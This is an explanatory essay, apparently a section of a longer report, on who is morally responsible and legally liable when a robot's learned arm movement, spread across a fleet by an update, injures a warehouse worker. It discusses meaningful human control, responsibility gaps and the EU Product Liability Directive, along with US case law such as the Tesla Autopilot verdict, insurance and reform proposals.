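In debates about autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners have demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to define it by proposing two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Having a person involved isn't enough, because the person's job might be to press a button whenever a light comes on.

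Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. We can test for tracking by asking whether the system would behave differently if an important fact were different. One image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

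The shelf example fails this test similarly. The important fact is whether someone's hand might be in the gap, but the policy produced the same reach whether or not people worked in the next aisle. The labels recorded whether the box was in place. At the first warehouse that evening, a correctly placed box also meant nobody was hurt, but only because the aisle was empty.

A monitor that kept the arm out of openings would help to meet the condition, even if the policy had no information about hands. The condition applies to people and machines together, so an engineer's reason for protecting the openings can govern the arm through the monitor. However, the definition doesn't specify whose reasons are relevant. The robot responded very well to the model supplier's wish for speed. Saying that it should have responded to the worker's safety requires a moral judgement that the definition doesn't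 supply.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. The shelf example fails this condition too, because Operator B knew about the hands and the model supplier had a recording of the reach, but nobody knew both. A thorough release review could bring this knowledge together, but a review in which the approver saw only a success rate would be little better than the example of the button and the light.

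Moral philosophers also use tracing to find an earlier choice that makes someone responsible. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for deciding to drink and drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to groups. Before a flight, a pilot should check that the aircraft's automatic systems will allow a safe response in an emergency. Responsibility traces back to the designers and inspectors if they did their jobs badly and the pilot reasonably relied on them.

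For Robot B, this leads back to the people who decided to update customers' robots without a proper check. Operator B also had a duty to check that its robot was safe to work beside, but it couldn't check a change that nobody had told it about. The two conditions identify what was missing, but not how much blame each person who failed to provide it deserves. They are therefore more useful for designing a fleet than for assigning blame after an accident.

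### Many hands

It can be hard to find one person to blame for what an organisation does, even when no learning machines are involved. When many people each contribute a little to a bad result, none of them may have known enough or had enough control to deserve blame for the whole. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI makes this problem worse. In their example, a car's behaviour depends on its driver, its maker, two software companies, several public agencies and the other drivers whose data helped train it.

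In the shelf example, some parties have better excuses than others. The labeller and operator A both seem blameless. The labeller's only task was to report whether the box was in place, and the report was accurate. Operator A had no reason to expect that its robot's movement would matter elsewhere. Operator B deserves some blame because it knew that people reached through the gap and should have asked whether the arm could ever enter it. The manufacturer delivered an update without finding out whether anyone had checked the movements it would produce. The model supplier probably deserves the most blame because it chose the goal, had the recording and could most easily have compared the paths.

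Kiener (2025) describes such situations as having an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm rather than none. This description fits the shelf example better than a responsibility gap does, as long as it doesn't let each company shift blame to the others. Blaming a company as a whole can also make sense, because a company can establish a review procedure and no single engineer can.

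Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further and denies that technology creates a distinctive gap. He describes responsibility as a flexible process that can extend to new kinds of technological entity. People respond to harm in several ways, such as demanding an explanation or insisting on better behaviour in future, and some of these responses could apply to a robot. Engineers can correct Robot B by retraining it, but the injured worker may reasonably also want an apology from somebody who could have prevented the accident.

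People have long debated how much that wish should count. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon suggest that the debate about machines repeats an earlier one about the role of feelings such as resentment in responsibility.

### When blame has no fitting target

The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that robots could create a "retribution gap". When someone gets hurt, people usually want to punish an individual. As Nyholm summarises the argument, a robot isn't fit to be punished, and perhaps no human is responsible enough to deserve punishment. Paying the victim doesn't remove the wish to punish someone. Some philosophers propose that everyone who uses automated cars should share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance. The operators in a learning fleet could share costs in the same way, since they all benefit from shared experience, but an injured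 worker might still feel that nobody had answered for the injury.

Danaher has since argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps because a machine can spare people the burden of choosing between two terrible options. Deciding which of two patients gets the last hospital bed might be an example. The shelf accident isn't, since nobody faced a painful choice and the company could have protected the worker's hand by taking about a second longer per box.

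The more immediate danger is that people who want to punish someone will choose the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents with automated systems and how the media reported them. A crumple zone is the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish found that a person near an automated system can similarly be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

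Her cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of an Air France airliner in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. They made serious mistakes, but they were relying on a misleading panel that others had designed. The Observer applies the idea to the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. The charge had some basis, because the driver was supposed to be watching the road. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that some moral blame also belongs to Uber, which chose to test an unsafe system in public, and to the state authorities that invited such tests.

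Elish's method can show how blame shifts onto the nearest person, but not how often it does. In the shelf example, the injured worker is the most likely target, because a manager could say that nobody should put a hand through a gap near a robot. If operator B had assigned someone on the floor to watch Robot B, that person might get the blame for not pressing the stop button within a fraction of a second.

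A remote supervisor would also be easy to blame. The job title suggests control, but the software would probably never have drawn the supervisor's attention to Robot B. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists other reasons such a person may have little real control: too little information, too little time and a tendency to accept whatever the system suggests. If a company adds a supervisor without solving these problems, the supervisor may mainly serve as someone to blame.

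### What experiments show about blame

Researchers have tested how people assign blame when machines are involved, but apparently not when one robot learned the harmful behaviour from another. *Who Is to Blame?*, a paper on virtual assistants, summarises some of the earlier work. Friedman found that American students held computers responsible when something went wrong, and Serenko found that users tended to hold a software agent more responsible if it seemed more autonomous.

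People at operator B might therefore blame Robot B itself, especially if the manufacturer had advertised it as able to learn. They might then blame themselves and one another less. *Who Is to Blame?* also reports Jones and Nisbett's suggestion that people tend to attribute other people's actions to character and their own to circumstances, so a manager might blame a worker's carelessness when the worker would blame an unguarded gap.

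If Elish is right, blame could also shift away from the machine. Suppose a person and an automated system share control of a car, both make mistakes and the car kills a pedestrian. If people tend to blame the nearest human, the person may get more blame than their share of the control justifies. Similarly, people who thought the worker had been careless to reach through the gap might blame the robot's makers too little.

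The comparison with the car is loose because the worker didn't share control of Robot B. To study how shared learning affects blame, researchers could describe the shelf accident to several hundred people, telling half that Robot B had learned the reach on site and half that the reach came from another company's robot. They could also vary whether anyone had reviewed the update. The results would show whom people blame, but that may not be who is morally responsible.

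### Blame, explanation and prevention

Finding someone to blame is only part of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the gap into four:

| Gap | What is missing | In the shelf example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who fairly deserves blame | Several parties deserve some, but each has at least a partial excuse |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own reasons and actions to others | Nobody can say why it seemed acceptable for the arm to cross the gap |
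| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | It would arise if, say, operator B were a public hospital that couldn't explain its supplier's policy |
| Active responsibility | People who know they must prevent harm, and are able and willing to do so | The model supplier ignored people near the shelves; operator B didn't know the robot had changed |

Someone can still be to blame for behaviour nobody reviewed, because somebody decided to let updates go out without review. If the central computer sends new weights automatically, that decision may date from when engineers designed the system, and the person who made it may have left the company. Even then, failing to check the updates is a poor excuse for not knowing what they would do. But without a record of what anyone saw or suspected, it may be impossible to tell whether that person was reckless or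 merely careless.

The lack of a review most weakens the explanation of what went wrong. If someone had reviewed the movement, the approver might have said, "We saw the shorter reach and thought that nobody could put a hand there." The worker could have challenged that mistake, and other companies could have learned from it. Without a review, investigators may still find out what caused the reach by retraining the policy with and without Robot A's run, but they can't find out why someone judged the movement safe, because nobody did. The model supplier can explain only why it had no review, and it owes the worker at least that explanation.

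The parties can act to prevent a repeat before either question is answered. The manufacturer can switch off the shelf skill, the model supplier can relabel the runs, and operator B can cover the gap, whether or not any of them was at fault. These duties depend on what each party can do now, so even the blameless labeller has a duty to report any arm that enters an opening. A labeller who expects to be blamed for Robot A's run is less likely to report the next strange movement, so operator A should promise not to punish people for honest reports.

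## Who pays when a learned behaviour injures someone

Somebody has to pay for an injured worker's medical treatment and lost wages, whether or not anyone deserves blame. Courts have two main ways to decide who pays. Under fault liability, people pay for an injury if they caused it by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays if its product was defective and the defect caused the injury, even if the company was careful.

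To win a fault claim against the model supplier, the worker would have to find out which tests the supplier ran and convince a court that a careful company would have run others. In a product claim, the court would look at the robot instead and ask whether people are entitled to expect an arm to stay out of an opening where workers put their hands. Such a claim can succeed even if there is a responsibility gap.

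### Which products and companies the EU rules cover

The EU's strict rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, which a correction in May moved forward by one day. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, so two identical robots in one aisle could fall under different rules. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) points out that the two systems will run side by side for a time.

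EU countries also have to write the Directive into national law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, although ten others had published drafts. A delay could leave the worker worse off, because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains it.

Software now counts as a product under the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the adopted text of the same law. Its preamble says this includes software in the cloud, so a policy on remote servers, like the one that controlled AgiBot's 96 robots, is covered too. Companies that develop AI systems count as manufacturers, so the worker could sue the model supplier, even though machinery law gives that supplier no duties. Operator A probably isn't a manufacturer, because it supplied only a recording and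 the Directive doesn't treat information as a product.

### When a learned behaviour is a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Preambles don't bind courts, but judges use them to interpret the law, and this one makes it hard for a manufacturer to avoid liability by arguing that nobody could predict what the robot would learn.

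Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A recall or rollback counts as evidence but doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective, so the manufacturer can withdraw a learned behaviour, such as a shorter reach, without automatically losing the case.

The preamble also allows a court to treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The European Parliament and Council had in mind products such as life-sustaining medical devices, which people expect to be especially safe. It is unclear whether robots with the same policy version would qualify. If they did, the first successful claimant could save hundreds of others from proving the defect again.

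Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, including updates, that the manufacturer still controls. A manufacturer has control if it is able to send updates. It is also liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety, but not if it supplies the update and the owner doesn't install it.

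### Proving the claim

The worker has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The European Parliament and Council explain that this evidence can include documents the company has to compile specially, such as a list of the runs used to train a policy. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.

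The disclosure order covers only evidence the defendant has, so a model supplier that routinely deleted its recordings might have nothing to disclose. The court would also presume a defect if the robot lacked logging equipment required by law, but machinery law doesn't seem to require training records. A company could therefore be better off in court if it had deleted the recording of Robot A's run, unless national rules on destroyed evidence prevent this.

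Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely but proving it is excessively difficult despite the disclosure. The claimant in the shelf accident might not need this presumption, since the robot's log would record the arm crossing the gap. It would matter more if a humanoid fell on someone after an update to its walking. The victim would have to show only that the update probably made the robot unsafe or caused the fall, without explaining how the neural network works. The manufacturer could then try to prove that something else caused the fall, such as a broken floor.

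A manufacturer can still avoid paying by proving that the most advanced knowledge available couldn't have revealed the defect, regardless of what the company itself knew. This defence would fail for the shorter reach, because a comparison of arm paths would have revealed it. A fault that injures someone once in 100,000 runs is harder to judge. AgiBot's fleet would need to run for about nine days for the fault to have a good chance of appearing, which is possible but longer than most companies would test a weekly update. Countries may remove this defence for specific types of product, and some already have.

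Time limits could block claims over robots that keep changing. An injured worker has three years to sue after learning, or having reason to learn, of the injury, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation also normally ends ten years after the product went on the market. If a robot sold in 2027 injured a worker in 2038 while running a policy trained that year, a claim about the robot would be too late unless the update was a substantial modification, which restarts the ten years. The worker might argue that the new policy is a separate product with its own ten years, but the Directive doesn't settle this.

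### If the manufacturer sent the update

In the original shelf example, the worker can sue the manufacturer, the model supplier or both, and collect the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are also liable. The worker can claim for medical costs, lost income and, where national law allows, pain. Operator B can't use the Directive to recover its own losses, because only individuals can claim under it and it doesn't cover damage to property used solely for work.

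The manufacturer's best defence is probably that the robot was safe and whoever installed it should have closed the gap. A court might accept this if the instructions required the installer to do so. The worker would then have to claim against the installer, which may count as the manufacturer of the complete machine. But if the robot was also defective, a mistake by operator B or the installer doesn't reduce what the robot's manufacturer owes, though the worker's own carelessness can. A large reduction seems unlikely here, since people reached through the gap all day and the manufacturer should expect lapses of concentration.

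The model supplier has a separate defence if the defect came from the manufacturer's instructions. For example, it might show that the manufacturer had asked for faster placement and rejected a rule about openings.

In many countries the worker would first receive money from a workplace accident scheme. In Germany, workers generally can't sue their employer unless it caused the injury deliberately. The Directive lets whoever takes over the worker's rights, such as an accident insurer, claim from the manufacturer.

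### If operator B downloaded the skill

Suppose instead that operator B bought the shelf skill from another company's online store. The worker can sue the skill's developer as a manufacturer of software. The robot's manufacturer is liable for the skill only if it authorised or consented to the skill's supply. Leaving the robot open to outside skills isn't consent, and neither is recommending certain brands. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a smart television that the manufacturer presents as including a video app. The manufacturer is liable for defects in the app even if the customer has to download it from another company's website. The robot's manufacturer could likewise be liable if its brochure presented the shelf skill as part of the product.

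The worker may still have a claim about the robot itself. Courts must consider how other products used with the robot are likely to affect it. If the manufacturer expected customers to install outside skills, it arguably should have added a monitor to keep the arm out of openings whichever skill was running.

It may be hard to prove which company's product was defective. The developer would blame the robot's own software, and the robot's manufacturer would blame the skill. As a distributor, the store would normally be liable only if it failed to identify its supplier or a responsible company in the EU within a month. The Directive's special rule for online platforms applies only to platforms that serve consumers.

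Operator B could become liable as a manufacturer if installing the skill was a substantial modification outside the original manufacturer's control. The Directive doesn't explain how this fits with national laws that prevent workers from suing their employer. The injured person is least likely to recover compensation if the robot itself was safe and the developer is a small foreign company with no importer and no money.

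### If a hobbyist gave the skill away

The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a skill for anyone to use and modify is therefore not strictly liable under it. Charging for the skill, or collecting personal data for purposes other than improving its security or compatibility, would make the activity commercial.

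If the robot's manufacturer had built the free skill into its product, it would be liable for any defect in the skill. If operator B found and installed the skill, the worker might have nobody to sue under the Directive. Operator B is liable only if it made a substantial modification, and the robot's manufacturer is liable only if the robot itself was defective or the manufacturer had approved the skill.

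The worker could still bring a fault claim against the hobbyist under national law, but would have to prove carelessness, and the hobbyist might be unable to pay. An accident scheme would probably cover the worker's treatment and some lost wages, but it might not cover a visitor who put a hand through the same gap.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law for fault claims like the one against the hobbyist. Its two main tools, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The claimant would still have had to prove that the defendant was at fault.

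The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) argues that the decision hurts victims more than businesses, since the proposal wouldn't have spared companies from different national liability rules. But the proposal would have had limited value in the shelf example. Robot B's policy probably isn't a high-risk system, so the disclosure rule wouldn't have covered it, and the presumption would have applied only if proving causation was excessively difficult.

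The European Parliament debated the subject again in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the AI Act doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. Some members also want a new law to cover harm during testing. The Product Liability Directive may not help someone injured by a prototype that its developer hasn't yet put on the market or into service.

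Britain may follow the EU in treating software as a product. Its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The Law Commission's final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to change the law.

### American claims

In the United States, an injured worker normally receives workers' compensation, which pays for treatment and part of lost wages regardless of who was at fault. In return, workers generally can't sue their employer for negligence. They can sue the machine's manufacturer, and may win far more. In November 2026, a Philadelphia jury found a scissor lift's manufacturer negligent and awarded $11 million to two workers hurt when the lift tipped over (Capriel, 2026, *Scissor Lift Maker Hit With $11M Injury Judgment In Philly*).

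Robot makers have faced such claims for decades. Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) mentions a Michigan jury that awarded $10 million in the early 1980s over a worker killed by a robotic system in a car factory. It adds that courts increasingly apply product law to software and AI, even when a company provides its robots as a service. State laws differ, but the worker could usually make three kinds of claim:

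| Claim | What the worker must show | Evidence in the shelf example |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | In many states, that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer; in others, that the product was more dangerous than people expect | A monitor could have kept the arm out of the gap |
| Failure to warn | That the company knew or should have known of a danger and didn't communicate it adequately | Operator B received no notice of the new reach |
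| Negligence | That the company didn't take reasonable care | Nobody compared the old and new arm paths |

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P · L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the injury without it and L is the size of the loss. In the earlier illustration, the shorter reach hit a hand once in 500 placements at a busy shelf. If each injury costs $20,000, the expected loss is $40 per placement. The wide reach takes a second longer, which costs about half a cent if the robot costs $20 an hour to run. Even if only one robot in 20 works at a busy shelf, the average expected loss is $2 per placement. Courts don't decide cases by arithmetic alone, and the company would say that it didn't know P, but it could have checked whether people ever reached through the gap.

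### The verdict against Tesla

The most important recent American case arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

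Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, for a fatal Model S crash. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that McGee's carelessness didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She dismissed claims of faulty manufacturing and misrepresentation but let a jury consider the design and the warnings.

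Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that a jury could find the design defective because drivers could switch Autopilot on where it wasn't designed to work, including the road in Key Largo. This reasoning would fit the shelf example well, because Robot B could use the shorter reach at a type of shelf where nobody had tested it.

The judge found that the manual's warnings seemed clear, but the victims argued that they were "inadequate due to their inaccessibility", according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025). Drivers had to find the warnings on the car's touchscreen. Operator B would have a stronger argument because it received no warning of the shorter reach.

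In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks this into $42.6 million for the victims' losses and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Since the $42.6 million was Tesla's 33% share, the full losses must have been about $129 million. Under the EU Directive, the driver's carelessness wouldn't have reduced what Tesla owed for those losses, but Tesla would have owed no punitive damages.

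Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In November it was still arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Business groups say that such verdicts could stifle new products (Kang (2026), in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of victims' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both could be right, since a large award may discourage a company both from skipping a test and from selling a robot.

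The case didn't involve behaviour that one machine had learned from another, and courts in other states wouldn't have to follow it. Many similar disputes end in private settlements, which give even less guidance. In 2024, General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to a pedestrian whom one of its cars had dragged, but no court ruled on what the car's designers should have done differently.

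### How contracts move the loss

A contract between companies can't reduce what they owe the worker under the EU Directive, but it can determine who bears the cost afterwards. The manufacturer might pay the worker and then recover the money from the model supplier, either under national law or through an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse. Indemnities are often capped. A cap of €1 million would cover one injury costing €20,000, but if the same update injured 1,000 people at the same cost each, the claims would total €20 million and the manufacturer would have to find the other €19 million.

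The Directive lets a manufacturer agree not to recover anything from a small software company. This helps start-ups that train policies but weakens their reason to test them. A manufacturer that agrees to this should insist on seeing the test results before it sends out an update.

Operator B's contract might require it to close openings near its robots and to report changes in how people use the aisle. If it broke those terms, the manufacturer could ask it to repay part of the worker's compensation. These terms are fair only if the manufacturer tells operator B when the robot's reach changes. Operator A would want a promise that it won't have to pay merely because another company's robot learned from its own.

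### Why a shared defect is hard to insure

Manufacturers usually buy product liability insurance, while operators insure against injuries to their staff. A defect shared by a whole fleet raises the price of this insurance and the size of the worst loss.

In the earlier comparison, expected claims for 1,000 robots were €200,000 whether or not they shared a policy, but the insurer needed €400,000 available for independent policies and €20 million for a shared one. Suppose customers' premiums cover the expected claims, and investors provide the rest for an 8% annual return. For independent policies, investors provide €200,000 and want €16,000 a year, so the total premium is about €216,000. For a shared policy, they provide €19.8 million and want almost €1.6 million, so the premium is about €1.8 million, more than eight times as much for the same average loss.

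A large insurer wouldn't need to set aside the full €20 million, because its other policies are unlikely to produce large claims at the same time. It could also pass some of the risk to a reinsurer. This works less well if many manufacturers license the same policy, since their robots could all have the same defect.

Insurers can limit their losses in the contract. Many product liability policies treat all injuries from one defect as a single event. With a limit of €5 million per event, the manufacturer in this example would have to pay the remaining €15 million itself. Some victims might get nothing if the manufacturer went bankrupt.

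An insurer could make cover depend on how the company releases updates. For example, it might cover a new version on only 20 robots for the first 150 hours. If the loss per robot were at most €20,000, the total loss during that time would be at most €400,000. The insurer would have a financial reason to check that the company followed the procedure, and regulators may lack the staff to check this themselves.

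### Proposals for reform

In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament warned that ordinary liability rules are hard to apply to robots that learn from their own experience (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). It asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a legal status for the most advanced robots.

In 2020 Parliament called for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI. The best argument for this is that an injured person can easily identify the operator, which benefits from the robot and chooses where to use it. A visitor hurt in operator B's warehouse wouldn't have to work out whether the robot, the update or a downloaded skill was at fault. Verfassungsblog objects that strict liability may be disproportionate for users without expertise. Operator B, for instance, couldn't have known about the shorter reach.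 Parliament's proposal partly met this objection by also covering "backend" operators, which provide data and continuing support. In a robot fleet, that would usually be the company that runs the update service.

Compulsory insurance would ensure that money was available even if the liable company went bankrupt, as it does for cars. But insurers have little data on learning robots, and the risk of a shared defect could make cover very expensive or impossible to buy. If insurance were compulsory, insurers would then decide which robots could be sold. The Directive requires the Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance by December 2030, and that report should show how serious this problem is.

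A compensation fund would help most when the skill came from a hobbyist or the liable company had no money. The Directive allows countries to set up funds for such cases, preferably without public money. Manufacturers could pay a fee for each robot they sell. The objection is that careful companies would pay for the mistakes of careless ones, and everyone would have less reason to test. A fund could reduce this problem by charging more to companies that skip release reviews and by recovering its payments from any liable company that investigators identified.

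Legal personhood would let a victim sue the robot itself, much as people can sue a company without identifying the employee at fault. The robot would need its own money or insurance to pay a claim. If someone has to provide that anyway, compulsory insurance would achieve much the same without making the robot a legal person. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea of personhood in 2018, and a common worry is that manufacturers could use it to avoid liability for their own decisions. Personhood also suits a learning fleet badly, because a court would still have to decide which robot was the defendant. Robot A learned the reach that Robot B was using when it broke the fingers, and both ran the same policy.
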